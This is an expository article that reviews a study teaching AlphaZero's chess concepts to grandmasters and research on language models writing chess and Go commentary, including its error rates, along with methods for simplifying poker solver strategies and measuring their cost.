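The published article does not name the players. According to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a Lichess post about the preprint, they were Vladimir Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave and Gukesh Dommaraju, who became world champion in 2024. Kramnik had already studied AlphaZero with members of the team, so at least one player knew its style well.

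Each player worked on three or four concepts, with a different set for each player. The study had three phases:

1. The player solved four puzzles for each concept.
2. The player saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's continuations.
3. The player solved new puzzles for the same concepts, about four for each.

The researchers assigned the puzzles to the first and last phases at random and never told the players which puzzles belonged together. According to the preprint, players had two hours for each round of solving and one hour to study the solutions, so a player with 12 puzzles had about ten minutes to solve each one and five to study its solution. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, but according to the preprint, the right move with the wrong reasoning counted as a mistake.

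| Player | Before seeing the solutions | After seeing the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The counts come from the published article, and the bottom row is their sum. The article gives the fourth player's gain as 6 percentage points, which fits 7 of 16 and the preprint's figure of 44%, so the article's 15 may be an error. One puzzle makes little difference to the total.

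The players called the positions "very complicated" and some of the moves "something new". They admired the ideas, and one said an idea was hard to spot even after seeing the solution.

### Provoking a pawn to h6

In one of the puzzles, Black has a knight on d4 and White has to choose a ninth move. The grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural move that develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero puts the bishop on g5. When Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6, the bishop goes back to e3.

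White's extra move loses no time because Black has also used one. The position is the same as after the grandmaster's choice, with the same side to move, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7. The difference matters in the line AlphaZero predicts.

Black castles and White exchanges knights on d4. White's queen takes the pawn that recaptured, leaving White a pawn ahead. Black's remaining knight jumps to g4, uncovering an attack on the queen from the bishop behind it. White ignores the threat and takes the knight with a pawn. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop recaptures. White has given up a queen for a knight, a bishop and a pawn, or nine points for seven, and goes on developing pieces. Schut and colleagues explain that White stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable; if that pawn were on h7, White would be lost.

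This explanation passes the test of changing one feature on the board, because the two versions differ only in that pawn. The Lichess post also gives a more ordinary reason for Bg5. If White plays Be3 at once, Black can exchange knights on f3, move the other knight to h5 and push the f-pawn to f5, with a good position. That push is weaker with the pawn on h6. A player could therefore find Bg5 for a familiar reason without seeing the queen sacrifice.

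Another puzzle for the same concept starts with the quiet move queen to d2 on White's move 21. In AlphaZero's line, White pushes a pawn to b4 five moves later, although the white king is on b1. Black's queen takes the pawn with check, and the king moves into the corner. White then gives up a knight on d5 and moves a rook from h3 to a3, attacking the black queen. The grandmaster understood the queen move as a way to protect f4, stop a black knight from reaching e4 and prepare b4, but called the pawn push "not natural".

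Both puzzles begin with a quiet move that improves a piece and prepares an unusual sacrifice. The researchers describe the concept as using tactical motifs against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive goals. That description would fit a large share of good chess, and they admit that it is not immediately clear what unites the two positions for AlphaZero. They also drew a graph relating the new concept vector to vectors for known concepts, which links it to White's advantage in space and to recapturing. These links fit the puzzles, but they would not help a player decide when to push a pawn in front of the king.

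The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before seeing the solutions and two of four afterwards. A player with a constant 25% chance of solving each puzzle would solve at least two of four about 26% of the time, so the improvement is weak evidence of learning.

The preprint also discusses a concept that the player did not learn. In one puzzle for this concept, White's solution is to push the g-pawn to g4 on move 33, and in another it is to push the a-pawn to a4 on move 18. The two moves are on opposite sides of the board and at different stages of the game, so a player who sees only the moves has little to connect them. The scores don't show whether the player failed because the idea is beyond people, because four examples are too few, or because the direction does not correspond to a single idea.

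### Did the players learn the concepts?

All four players improved, and their combined score nearly doubled. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero.

That standard error looks too small. A total gain of 11 puzzles, with eight concepts up and two down, implies a standard error of at least 0.32, whatever the individual gains were. The average would then be at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero. A cruder test assumes that each of the ten concepts that changed was equally likely to go up or down, in which case at least eight would go up about 5.5% of the time. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gain, but the evidence is much weaker than the published figure suggests. Player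 1, who solved nothing at first, contributed five of the 11 extra solutions. The researchers say the small sample makes the study only a proof of concept.

The players needed new puzzles after the teaching phase because they had seen the solutions to the old ones. Random assignment keeps the new puzzles from being systematically easier. But with four puzzles per concept in each round, one round can easily be harder by chance, and the researchers list puzzle difficulty among the factors that may have affected the results.

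A more serious problem is that no group solved both sets of puzzles without the teaching. The players had just seen 12 or 16 solutions in which AlphaZero rejected natural moves, so they might have done better just by distrusting their first choice and looking for something strange. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but answer that top players search for non-obvious ideas all the time, so such a hint should affect them less than weaker players. That is reasonable, but these players had solved only a quarter of the puzzles before the hint, so it could still have helped them a lot.

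The researchers could have tested whether the hint explained the gain by adding a control, as they had for the networks. There, they had trained some student networks on a concept and others on random positions, then tested both. Each grandmaster had a different set of concepts, so the researchers could have also tested each player on puzzles from another player's set. If scores had risen only on the studied concepts, the hint would not explain the gain.

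Other studies with chess players include a condition without help. Cui and colleagues rotated three groups of puzzles so that each group appeared with and without a written strategy. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) taught forks (attacks on two pieces at once) and pins (attacks on a piece that shields another) to learners who received no explanations, empty "placebic" ones or ones they could act on. Everyone solved the same puzzles in the same order. It would be hard to assemble large groups of world-class players for such an experiment, but the AlphaZero study could have rotated concepts among its four players.

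A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, so a higher score shows that the players agreed with AlphaZero more often, which is not quite the same as playing better. Schut and colleagues had screened out lines of similar value when looking for concepts, but a person may still have a good practical reason to play another move. They note that AlphaZero plays for the best move, while people also exploit an opponent's limited strength, time and energy.

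The grandmasters may also have known the ideas but missed one critical move, such as the queen sacrifice after Bg5, as the Lichess poster suspects. The preprint's scoring rule required the right reasoning, but this does not remove the doubt, since a player can understand an idea and reject it after a miscalculation. If the poster is right, the study mostly exposed a gap in calculation, which teaching a concept can only partly close.

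The teaching was limited in that the players saw AlphaZero's lines but could not try their own moves and see how it would answer. The researchers suggest adding this interaction in future. They also think more time might have led to deeper insights.

### Concepts without words

Schut and colleagues did not describe the concepts to the players in words. They argue that labels would oversimplify the concepts and that strong players are used to learning from themed puzzles. In one example, White seems to be attacking Black's king on f8, and most players would capture on h5 with the rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board, the only plan that keeps the advantage. The closest label the researchers could offer was "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board".

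Teaching a concept without putting it into words avoids a false explanation, but it also makes the concept hard to pass on. A grandmaster who has learned it cannot tell a pupil what it is, and nobody can check whether two players learned the same thing. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people need new words for machine concepts, because existing words only partly overlap with them. A useful new word has to be specific enough to mean something and general enough to come up often.

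A new word does not guarantee understanding, however. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught language models new words for concepts such as flattery. Some of the models' descriptions of these words used what the researchers call machine-only synonyms, which seemed unrelated to human readers but produced the same behaviour in the models. An engine's concept could likewise have a description that works for a machine but means nothing to a player.

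*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a test of learning that does not require describing the concept in words. In its example, a person studies "superhuman chess concept 23" through examples and quizzes, then predicts the concept's value in new positions. For the AlphaZero concepts, a researcher could mix prototypes of one concept with equally difficult positions that do not show it, and ask the player to tell them apart. A player who had only become more willing to try strange moves would do no better than guessing. This would directly test whether the player had learned the concept, whereas the grandmasters' scores also depended on calculation and general chess strength.

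### What others can repeat

No other group appears to have repeated the experiment with players. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the original work as pioneering and notes that few studies have used the knowledge of superhuman programs to teach people. It instead uses records of people solving puzzles to find the ones that help them learn.

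*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends the method for finding concepts to Leela, an engine that anyone can study. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. The paper compares good lines of play with worse ones to separate the features that belong to each and sort them into a taxonomy.

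Schut and colleagues could not release AlphaZero's code or games, which are proprietary, and they kept the players' individual answers private. However, they published all the prototypes from the human study. Outsiders can therefore use Stockfish or Leela to check whether AlphaZero's move is clearly best in each puzzle, and can give the same puzzles to other strong players, including some who never see the solutions.

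## Letting a program write the commentary

Schut and colleagues taught AlphaZero's concepts without words, partly because labels would oversimplify them. Programs that write commentary can produce a fluent paragraph about any move, but the paragraph may be wrong about where the pieces stand, what happens next or why the move is good.

### Forum comments, engine output and concepts

In 2018 Harsh Jhamtani and colleagues trained a program on comments that players had written about individual moves on an online chess forum. Such a program learns what people tend to write after a certain kind of move, but it cannot check whether a comment is true of the position. Many human comments are also poor training material. In *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026), Kim, Sheng and colleagues collected about 25,000 annotated examples from chess books and online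 forums for a newer program. They kept only 10,000 after removing poor comments and those that contradicted an engine, such as praise for a blunder.

Researchers often scored these programs by comparing their wording with a human comment on the same move. A sound comment about a different aspect of the move therefore scores badly, while one that copies the human phrasing but names the wrong square can score well.

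Later systems gave the language model help from an engine. In 2022 Andrew Lee and colleagues passed an engine's moves and evaluations to a language model as text. *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* introduced concept-guided commentary, which also gives the language model familiar concepts from a Leela network. The concepts help the language model decide what to write about, but they may not be what led the network to choose the move. Commercial services such as DecodeChess also turn engine analysis into sentences for players.

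### How often the sentences are wrong

Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, asked six language models to explain 325 chess moves to an intermediate player. They split each commentary into claims, and each claim into single facts that a chess program can check. One claim was that a queen move to e4 centralised the queen, attacked a bishop on b4 and prepared to enter along the e-file. The queen had moved to the centre from b1, but it could reach only as far as c4 along the fourth rank, and Black's pawn on e5 blocked the file. Two of the three facts were false, so the claim counted as wrong.

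Four of the models also wrote commentary with access to chess tools. These included Stockfish, a legality check and a lookup of the squares each piece attacks. The table shows each model's results without tools, then with them:

| Model | Wrong facts | Fully correct claims | Expert ideas mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0%, then 9.2% | 53.9%, then 59.4% | 44.6%, then 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8%, then 13.4% | 55.3%, then 56.4% | 45.3%, then 58.3% |
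| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8%, then 7.5% | 74.3%, then 74.1% | 58.2%, then 60.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7%, then 14.4% | 40.5%, then 57.1% | 30.1%, then 57.2% |

The tools removed many wrong facts, but the share of fully correct claims barely changed for three of the models. A claim is correct only if all its facts are true and the stated connection between them holds. In "The knight is strong because no pawn can attack it", for example, both facts may be true but the "because" wrong. Models with tools may also fit more facts into each claim, which gives it more chances to be wrong.

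The last column covers the 125 positions with expert annotations. Each position had only one expert source, so a commentary with a different but valid idea got no credit. Even so, the low scores suggest that a model with all the facts still has trouble selecting the ones that matter.

Stockfish rated 41 of 265 moves bad. Without tools, GPT-5.4 called 39 of the moves bad, but only five of those were among Stockfish's 41. With tools, it called 43 bad, including all 41. The model had learned the verdicts from Stockfish, so the agreement doesn't show whether its reasons were right.

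The true error rates are probably higher than the table shows. GPT-5.4 also judged the claims, using the tools, and four players rated between 1800 and 2200 on Lichess checked 50 of its verdicts. The players agreed 83–94% of the time when it had marked a claim wrong, but only 14–57% of the time when it had marked one correct, although the latter range is based on about 15 claims.

A judge without tools does much worse. Hebbar and colleagues tested the language-model judge introduced with concept-guided commentary, which received a reference comment and engine analysis but could not look anything up on the board. Of 264 commentaries with at least half their facts wrong, it gave about 40% a relevance score of at least 4 out of 5.

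Teaching a model how the pieces move before it learns to comment also helps. Kim and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to find the best move, list legal moves and work out the position after a move, and then trained it on commentary. In a test of only 50 examples, 50.7% of its claims were fully correct, compared with 33.7% for a model trained on commentary alone, and wrong facts fell from 39.0% to 23.2%.

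The format of the position mattered too. Before any training, the same model worked out the next position correctly 47.4% of the time from a text diagram of the board, but only 3.9% of the time from the compact notation that chess programs use. The models that practised on diagrams wrote longer continuations with more illegal moves, so a more detailed explanation can be less reliable.

### Connecting the language model to the engine's network

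An engine's text output leaves out most of what its network computed. Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, built LLAMIA to measure this loss. When LLAMIA's language model consults Leela, it receives the usual text listing the top moves with their probabilities and evaluations. It also receives 32 lists of numbers, which a small trained network computes from Leela's activations and the language model processes as if they were words.

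The researchers also trained a second model in the same way but gave it only the text. A language-model judge scored LLAMIA's commentary 0.75 and the text-only model's 0.40, on a scale from 0 to 1. Harini and colleagues call this gap "verbalization debt". When the researchers shuffled the lists of numbers, LLAMIA's performance fell towards the text-only model's, so the improvement came from what the lists contained.

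The twin saw a short text summary in a fixed format, and a fuller one with longer lines might have narrowed the gap. The training also rewarded each system according to the measure that later scored it, so a high score may partly reflect fitting that measure rather than better commentary.

Human players gave some independent support. Twelve players rated at least 1700 compared the two systems' commentaries and preferred LLAMIA's in 72.2% of 180 judgments. They saw a larger difference in strategic insight than in accuracy. However, they judged the quality of the commentary, not whether it gave Leela's actual reasons for a move.

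LLAMIA also learned to compare moves without instruction. In about 40% of its commentary attempts, it played an alternative move, consulted Leela about the new position and compared the two moves. On every task, the twin mostly adopted the engine's first choice.

### How QUEEN learned to explain

QUEEN, which Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in October 2026, both chooses a move and explains it. It combines the Leela network described earlier with SmolLM3, a general 3-billion-parameter language model with almost no chess training. Sixteen connecting blocks let the language model draw on Leela's activations for all 64 squares as it writes. Each block has a gate that starts at zero and opens gradually during training, so the connection has no effect at first.

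The language model then had to learn to read the activations. Bhaskar and colleagues trained the connection on questions with answers that a program could generate and check. The questions came in four stages:

| Stage | Example question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces on the board | Which pieces are on the g-file? | 99.97% |
| Possible moves | Which pieces can give check to the black king? | 98.97% |
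| Pieces after given moves | After the bishop goes to h4, what is on the fourth rank? | 99.97% |
| Possible moves after given moves | After the pawn goes from e3 to e4, what attacks or defends d5? | 96.07% |

The last two stages gave the model between one and eight moves to follow. Leela and the language model stayed fixed throughout, and only the connection and some new symbols for pieces and squares changed.

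GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger language model from OpenAI, then wrote explanations for 15,000 positions. The researchers kept the 8,602 explanations whose recommended move was legal and lowered the expected win rate by less than ten percentage points. The first version, trained on these, had a rating of 1782. Leaving out either Leela or the questions cut the rating to 514, the same as that of another model that lost all 32 of its games. The activations therefore did not help a language model that had not learned to read them.

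Seven rounds of further training followed, each starting from several hundred thousand positions:

1. The current version explains a position and names three promising moves. If all three are mistakes, Stockfish's choice replaces the worst.
2. It explains each of the three positions that these moves lead to.
3. If one of the new explanations recommends a mistake, the process starts again from that position. The program gives up after five attempts.
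4. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, merges the three explanations into one for the original position, covering why one move is best and what is wrong with the others. Its instructions forbid it to add any analysis of its own.
5. Stockfish compares the merged line with the model's original line at the first move where they differ. The program discards the merged explanation if its move is worse or illegal.
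6. The remaining explanations become the training data for the next version.

The procedure resembles minimax, except that it passes explanations as well as scores up from later positions. Suppose the three new positions score −2.25, +1.03 and +2.68 for the opponent, who moves next. The merged explanation has to recommend the move that leads to −2.25, the worst for the opponent, and use the other two explanations to show why those moves are worse. With training, the model learns to write in one attempt what previously took three explanations and a merger.

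The ratings after each round were 2024, 2187, 2346, 2539, 2434, 2559 and 2697. The rating fell once, but each figure is based on only 32 games, so small differences between rounds may be due to chance.

### Strong moves and weak concepts

Bhaskar and colleagues compared QUEEN with frontier language models and with C1, a chess model of similar size that learned from larger language models. The ratings use the Lichess blitz scale, on which the median grandmaster is rated 2730. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the scores out of 5, using a high reasoning setting.

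| Measure | QUEEN | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | C1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 2697 | 2201 | 2071 | 514 |
| Puzzles where the first move is not a mistake | 91.6% | 82.5% | 81.9% | 43.2% |
| Puzzles where the whole line has no mistakes | 68.8% | 66.9% | 65.1% | not tested |
| Soundness of the lines discussed | 3.51 | 3.55 | 3.51 | 2.48 |
| Correct use of concepts | 2.76 | 3.30 | 3.61 | 2.16 |
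| Fluency | 4.45 | 4.98 | 4.99 | 4.94 |

C1 lost all 32 games but was more fluent than QUEEN, so good prose says little about the chess behind it.

QUEEN's advantage comes mostly from the first move. When its first move was sound, the rest of the line was free of mistakes about 75% of the time, compared with 81% for Gemini and 79% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its lead of 1.9 percentage points over Gemini for whole lines could easily be due to chance in a test of 1,000 puzzles. It matters more to a reader that nearly a third of QUEEN's lines contain at least one mistake.

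Its score of 2.76 for concepts means that it often uses chess terms wrongly. The judge's instructions define a score of 3 as generally correct with serious errors about themes or patterns, and a score of 2 as mostly false. A sample explanation that Bhaskar and colleagues published shows what such errors look like. It recommends the queen move Qc2 and contains these statements:

- A black knight on f8 "is still on its starting square". Knights start on b8 and g8.
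- Black "possesses the bishop pair", the advantage of having both bishops when the opponent does not. White also has two bishops, on d3 and f2.
- A black knight going to b6 would challenge the white bishop on d3. A knight on b6 does not attack d3.

Such errors last because nothing in the training checks the words. In every round, Stockfish checks the moves and removes explanations with worse lines. But if the explanation of a later position calls a move a fork when it attacks only one piece, the merging model may carry the error into the new explanation, which then becomes training data. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the training rounds cannot teach QUEEN to describe patterns it has never seen described.

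The scores need caution because the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, was rating its own explanations and had also written the ones QUEEN first learned from. Stockfish's lines and an automatic blunder check helped it assess moves, but it had to rely more on its own knowledge of chess to assess concepts, where it gave itself the highest score. The ranking may therefore favour GPT-5.6 Sol, but the errors in the sample are easy to confirm on a board.

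QUEEN also plays worse than the Leela network inside it. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of putting an expert network's knowledge into language, which they call "verbalization debt", a borrowed term. Another possible cause is that QUEEN writes its analysis before giving its final answer, so a false statement early in the text can lead it to a worse move.

### Whether the reasons came first

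A system like QUEEN could take Leela's top move and then write a plausible reason for it. Bhaskar and colleagues tested for this with 1,000 positions in which at least five moves were within three percentage points of the best one. QUEEN picked Leela's top move in 46.2% of them, another of Leela's top five in 39.1%, and a move outside the top five in 14.7%. The researchers concluded that QUEEN does not simply copy Leela's choice.

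This is reasonable, but it does not show that the written reasons led to the move. QUEEN could choose the move itself and invent the reasons afterwards. A somewhat inaccurate copy of Leela would also often choose a different move from Leela's when several moves are nearly equal. The order of the text doesn't show this either, since the sample explanation announces Qc2 in its second paragraph and discusses the alternatives later. A more informative test, like the checks on an engine's grounds described earlier, would be to change a reason partway through the text and see whether the recommended move changes.

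A variant of QUEEN shows that explanations can improve a model's play without being faithful. The researchers replaced GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations with sentences that a program built from templates. For each move, the program found which terms of Stockfish's old evaluation formula, such as mobility or king safety, had changed most, and described up to three of them. But the search that chose the moves used a different evaluator, Stockfish's neural network. After three rounds of training, this variant had a rating of 2497, compared with 2346 for the main version at the same stage.

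The template-based program added moves that Maia predicts for players rated 1100, so the text could show why a tempting move fails. Other explainers could use this feature. The program called one line better than another only after its analysis had covered the opponent's other replies.

### Commentary on Go

Go has many human comments, and several projects have paired them with KataGo's analysis. The Go Teaching Ladder is an archive of about 10,000 games that stronger players reviewed for weaker ones. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) describes a set of about 69,000 positions from the archive's reviews by dan-ranked players. For each position, KataGo supplies the win rate, the score lead, up to ten lines of play and an ownership map. If a reviewer wrote that a group was weak, a program can check whether the ownership values for the group's stones are uncertain.

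*Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) uses the same archive to train a language model. A stone or group is in atari if the opponent can capture it on the next move, and a move is sente if the opponent has to answer it. A rule-based program labels each move with Go terms based on the surrounding stones, and KataGo supplies the win rate. The reason for the move still comes from the reviewer's comment, and neither label is a check on that reason. A comment such as "Atari, so White must answer" is false if losing the stones does White little harm. One of the paper's tests uses atari that are not sente.

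*Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) describes a larger set of 100,000 comments by professionals and top amateurs. In one, on move 76 of a game, the commentator predicts Black's next jump and adds that Black, who is behind, is "seeking to employ extraordinary measures". This may describe a human player well, but a language model trained on such comments is likely to describe engines in the same way, as commentators did with AlphaGo in 2016.

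*GameCommBench* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested commentary on chess, Go, football, basketball and the video game League of Legends. It separated descriptions of events from analysis and background information. For analysis, a language model split each comment into statements and the links between them, then checked both against the game. "The wall has no weak points, so Black can attack the stone below it" has two statements and one link. The link counts as correct only if both statements are true and the second follows from the first.

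On average across the five games, 25% of the six models' analytical statements and links passed the check. GPT-5.4 did best with 44%. Human commentary scored 78%, although its chains of reasoning were shorter than GPT-5.4's. The human commentators wrote little and were mostly right, which is a good example for anyone explaining an engine's move.

The checker was itself a language model, and its verdicts on the links matched those of human annotators only 81% of the time, so some of the 22% of human analysis that failed the check may be correct.

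More reasoning time improved the analysis in chess and Go by amounts that varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 21% to 53%, GPT-5.4 from 25% to 36%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 24% to 25%. Zheng and colleagues call this measure faithfulness, but it compares the text with the position, not with what led an engine to choose a move.

### Checking a written explanation

A reader with a board and a free engine can find most of these errors in a few minutes. The checks do not show whether the text will help a player, which Cui and colleagues tested separately by having players follow written strategies. They are worth doing in this order, because a failure at an early step often makes the later ones unnecessary:

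1. Play every move on the board. If a move is illegal, ignore everything in the explanation that depends on it.
2. Run the engine on each position in the line and look for sudden changes in the score. QUEEN's developers count a loss of ten percentage points in expected win rate as a mistake, which by Lichess's formula is a fall from 0.00 to about −1.10. Check the opponent's moves as well, because a line that works only after a bad reply proves nothing.
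3. Find every claim about the pieces on the board. If the text mentions an attack, check that the piece reaches the square and that nothing is in the way. If it says "because", change that feature and see whether the engine still prefers the move.
4. Look for the best reply to the move the reader would have played, and check that the same reply is not just as good against the recommended line.

QUEEN's sample explanation has a gap at the fourth step. It advises against pushing a pawn to e4 at once because, after a pawn exchange there, Black's knight jumps to g4 and attacks the bishop on f2. But in the recommended line, White makes the same push two moves later, the same exchange follows, and the knight can still attack the bishop from g4. The explanation gives no reason why the jump would be worse for White the first time than the second.

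## Simplifying a poker solver's strategy and measuring the cost

Chess and Go players can see the whole position, so an explanation can compare two moves on one board, but poker players cannot see each other's cards. If a player bets only with strong hands, opponents can fold to every bet, so a good strategy also bets with some weak hands. A solver, a program that computes near-unbeatable strategies for a given situation, therefore outputs a table of probabilities for every hand the player could hold. Nobody can memorise all these tables, so players simplify them. A program can calculate how much the simplified strategy loses, which nobody can do for rules drawn from an engine's chess games.

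In Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, each player gets two private cards. Up to five shared cards then appear on the board: three on the flop, one on the turn and one on the river. Players bet after the deal and after each of these stages. A player facing a bet can fold (give up the pot), call (match the bet) or raise. A player facing no bet can check (pass). If nobody folds, the best five-card hand wins.

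A player's range is the set of hands they could hold at a given point, with the probability of each. With two players left, a solver looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. Poker players call this "game-theory optimal", or GTO, play.

### A short rule that is exact

Suppose the river card has been dealt, the pot is P and one player can bet B. The bettor's hand either certainly beats the defender's or certainly loses to it. A bet with a losing hand is a bluff.

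Let x be the share of bets that are bluffs. A defender who calls wins P + B against a bluff and loses B against a winning hand, which averages

x(P + B) − (1 − x)B.

Folding gives 0, so the defender should always call if the average payoff from calling is positive and always fold if it is negative. Either response would give the bettor a reason to change strategy, so in equilibrium the average is 0 and x = B / (P + 2B).

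Let c be the share of bets that the defender calls. A bluff wins P when the defender folds and loses B when the defender calls, which averages

(1 − c)P − cB.

If the opponent calls with frequency c, betting B into a pot of P with a losing hand earns (1 − c)P − cB on average, while checking it earns 0. The two are equal when c = P / (P + B), which players call the minimum defence frequency.

| Pot | Bet | Bluffs as a share of bets | How often the defender calls |
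|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 33% | 50% |
| 100 | 50 | 25% | 67% |

Each formula sets one player's frequency so that the other player has nothing to gain by changing. If a bettor should bluff a third of the time, for example, it is because the defender then does equally well by calling or folding.

Both formulas match the solution of the game in *Stripped-down poker*, a tutorial for the game-theory program Gambit. Two players put in a dollar each, making a pot of $2, and one of them sees a king or a queen and can bet another dollar. In the solution, this player always bets the king and bets the queen a third of the time, so a quarter of the bets are bluffs. The other player calls two thirds of the time.

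The rule is exact only when hands divide this neatly. Before the river, a weak hand can still improve, and a defender whose whole range is weak should fold more often.

### What a solver's table looks like

Ganzfried and Yusuf (2016), in *Computing Human-Understandable Strategies*, solved a small game with a ten-card deck. Each player puts in 50 cents and gets a card from 1 to 10. The first player can bet up to $3 in ten-cent steps, and the second can call or fold. When all cards are equally likely, the first player always checks with 3 to 6 and always bets with 7 to 10. The strategy for the two lowest cards looks arbitrary, but the bluffing formula accounts for it:

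| Bet | Strong card that always bets this | Weak cards that bet this | Bluffs as a share of bets | B / (P + 2B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 7 | The 1, 9.1% of the time | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| $0.30 | 8 | The 2, 23.1% of the time | 18.8% | 18.8% |
| $0.60 | 9 | The 1, 26.6%, and the 2, 10.9% | 27.3% | 27.3% |
| $1.80 | 10 | The 1, 64.3% of the time | 39.1% | 39.1% |

The frequencies in the third column add up to 134%, with 100% from always bluffing with the 1 and 34% from bluffing with the 2. The 1 is the first choice for bluffing because it can never win by checking, whereas the 2 sometimes beats a 1. An explanation of why the 2 is a bluff 34% of the time therefore has to mention the other cards.

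Real tables are much larger. On any flop a player could hold 1,176 different two-card hands, and there are 1,755 strategically different flops. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (Wang, Beardsell and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the eight of spades, six of hearts and five of diamonds on the board. The player to act has bet and the opponent has raised. With the ten of diamonds and nine of clubs, the solver calls 63% of the time, raises again 37% of the time and never folds. With the jack and four of clubs, it always folds. Both hands need a 7 for a straight, but only the ten and nine would then make the highest one possible.

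### Two ways to lose

Simplifying a strategy can cost money in two ways. Lost expected value is what the simplified strategy loses on average against the solver's strategy. Exploitability is what it loses against an opponent who knows it and plays the best possible response.

Take a pot of 100 and a bet of 100, with the bettor equally likely to hold a winning or a losing hand. The bettor always bets the winning hands. The table gives the bettor's average winnings from the pot and any call:

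| Losing hands that bluff | Against the equilibrium defender | Against a defender who adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Half (the equilibrium) | 75 | 75 |
| 40% | 75 | 70 |
| None | 75 | 50 |
| All | 75 | 50 |

The equilibrium defender calls half the time, so bluffing and checking a losing hand earn the same, and the bettor earns 75 in every row. An opponent who adapts folds every time to a bettor who never bluffs and calls every time against one who always does. Either habit then costs the bettor 25, a quarter of the pot. Bluffing 40% of the time instead of 50% costs only 5, so an approximate frequency is good enough for most players.

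Checking a winning hand is a different kind of mistake, because it earns 100 instead of 150 even if the defender never adapts. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) call this an expected-value mistake and the other kind a frequency mistake. They point out that only frequency mistakes are possible in rock-paper-scissors. Someone who always plays rock breaks even against a random opponent but loses every time to one who notices and plays paper.

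### The usual simplifications

Players mostly use four simplifications:

- **One bet size.** The solver often splits a hand between sizes. In an example from Phil Galfond's *Exploiting GTO Bet Sizing*, some hands lean towards a big bet and others towards a small one, but all of them use both sizes a lot. Galfond, a professional player, says well-studied players either settle on one size or learn which hands prefer which.
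- **Betting every hand.** On some boards players bet a third of the pot with their whole range. This works best where their range is much the stronger. Even a hopeless hand breaks even with such a bet if the opponent folds a quarter of the time.
- **Fixed choices.** A player always takes the solver's most frequent action. An article in Card Player, a poker magazine, warns against reading a split of 98% and 2% between two bet sizes as a verdict that the first is better. A solver mixes two actions only when they are worth the same, so the fixed choice loses nothing by itself.
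- **Grouping boards.** A player learns one plan for boards of the same kind. A king, seven and two of different suits offer few draws, for instance, so frequent small bets suit the player who raised before the flop. A jack, ten and eight call for larger and rarer bets.

In *Simplify Your Strategy*, Galfond accepts the loss from using one bet size because he studies less and makes fewer mistakes. He says the loss rarely occurs in practice, since the calculation assumes an opponent who knows he will use only that size. This is a fair point about exploitability, but it doesn't apply to expected-value mistakes, which lose money against any opponent. Galfond gives no figure for either loss.

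### What the published figures show

Wang and colleagues measured both costs for one kind of simplification. They trained a decision tree to imitate a commercial solver, using over 250 million decisions on the flop and turn. At each branch the tree could use only five of 156 quantities, such as the strength of a draw. Its choices lost an average of 0.44% of the pot in expected value. At that rate, 100 decisions in pots of ten big blinds (a big blind is a compulsory bet that players use as a unit) would cost 4.4 big blinds. Provost and colleagues put a strong professional's win rate at around 5 big blinds per 100 hands, though many hands end before the flop and so involve no such decisions.

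The researchers also built trees for two complete river situations and calculated their exploitability exactly, getting 0.34% of the pot in one and 0.35% in the other. Trees that could use every quantity were exploitable for 0.13% and 0.15%, so the limit of five quantities added about 0.2% of the pot to exploitability. The commercial solver itself is within 0.3% of the pot of an exact equilibrium.

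These figures are probably better than a person could achieve. Some of the tree's quantities are expected values from the solver, and a player at the table can only estimate them. The river trees were also trained and tested on the same two situations.

Rules that people wrote lose more. Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, turned expert advice into a program with 23 classes of hand, about 60 betting sequences and a budget for each hand. A pair with the board's highest card, for example, can usually bet in two rounds and call in all three, while a middle pair can call in only one or two. They tested the rules over at least 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, a near-equilibrium program from a company that sells poker training:

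| Player | Loss in big blinds per 100 hands |
|---|---|
| The rules, applied mechanically | 13.2 |
| GPT-5.5, an OpenAI language model, without the rules | 13.2 |
| GPT-5.5 with the rules | 5.7 |

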